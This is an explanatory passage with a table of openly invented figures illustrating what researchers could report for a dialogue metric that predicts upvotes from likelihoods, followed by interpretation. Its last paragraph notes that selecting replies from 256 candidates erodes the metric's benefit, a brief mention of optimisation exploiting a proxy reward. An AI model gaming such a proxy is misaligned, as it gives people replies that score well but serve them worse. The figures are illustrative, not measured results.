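The table shows what researchers could report when they propose a dialogue metric. It uses invented figures for a metric that combines forward and reverse likelihood to predict upvotes.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoring model | A named version of an open base model |
| Level of comparison | Single replies: 5,000 pairs from 1,000 messages. Whole models: averages for 12 chatbots |
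| Pairwise accuracy | 0.62, with a standard error of 0.010 that allows for pairs from the same message |
| Length baseline | 0.59 |
| Word baseline | 0.60, so the metric leads by 0.02 (standard error 0.008) |
| Non-monotonic fit | 0.63 on new pairs after adding a squared term |
| Correlation between chatbot averages | 0.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.87 |
| Second human signal | Accuracy of 0.54 on 600 choices by paid judges (standard error 0.020) |
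| After optimisation | People prefer the metric's choice from 4, 16 and 256 candidates to a random candidate 56, 60 and 51 per cent of the time (400 comparisons each) |

These results would support the claim that the metric predicts upvotes slightly better than word choice alone. The squared term adds too little to suggest a strong inverted-U relationship. The metric may not predict the paid judges' preferences at all, since its accuracy on them is only two standard errors above chance. Twelve chatbots are too few to show whether it can rank whole models.

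The last row matters most for using the metric as a target. Using it to choose from 16 candidates improves the replies, but choosing from 256 removes nearly all of the benefit, so the metric would probably make a poor training reward. Researchers should run this test first because it takes far fewer resources than training a chatbot. If the metric passes, they can train a chatbot on it and ask people to compare its replies from before and after training.
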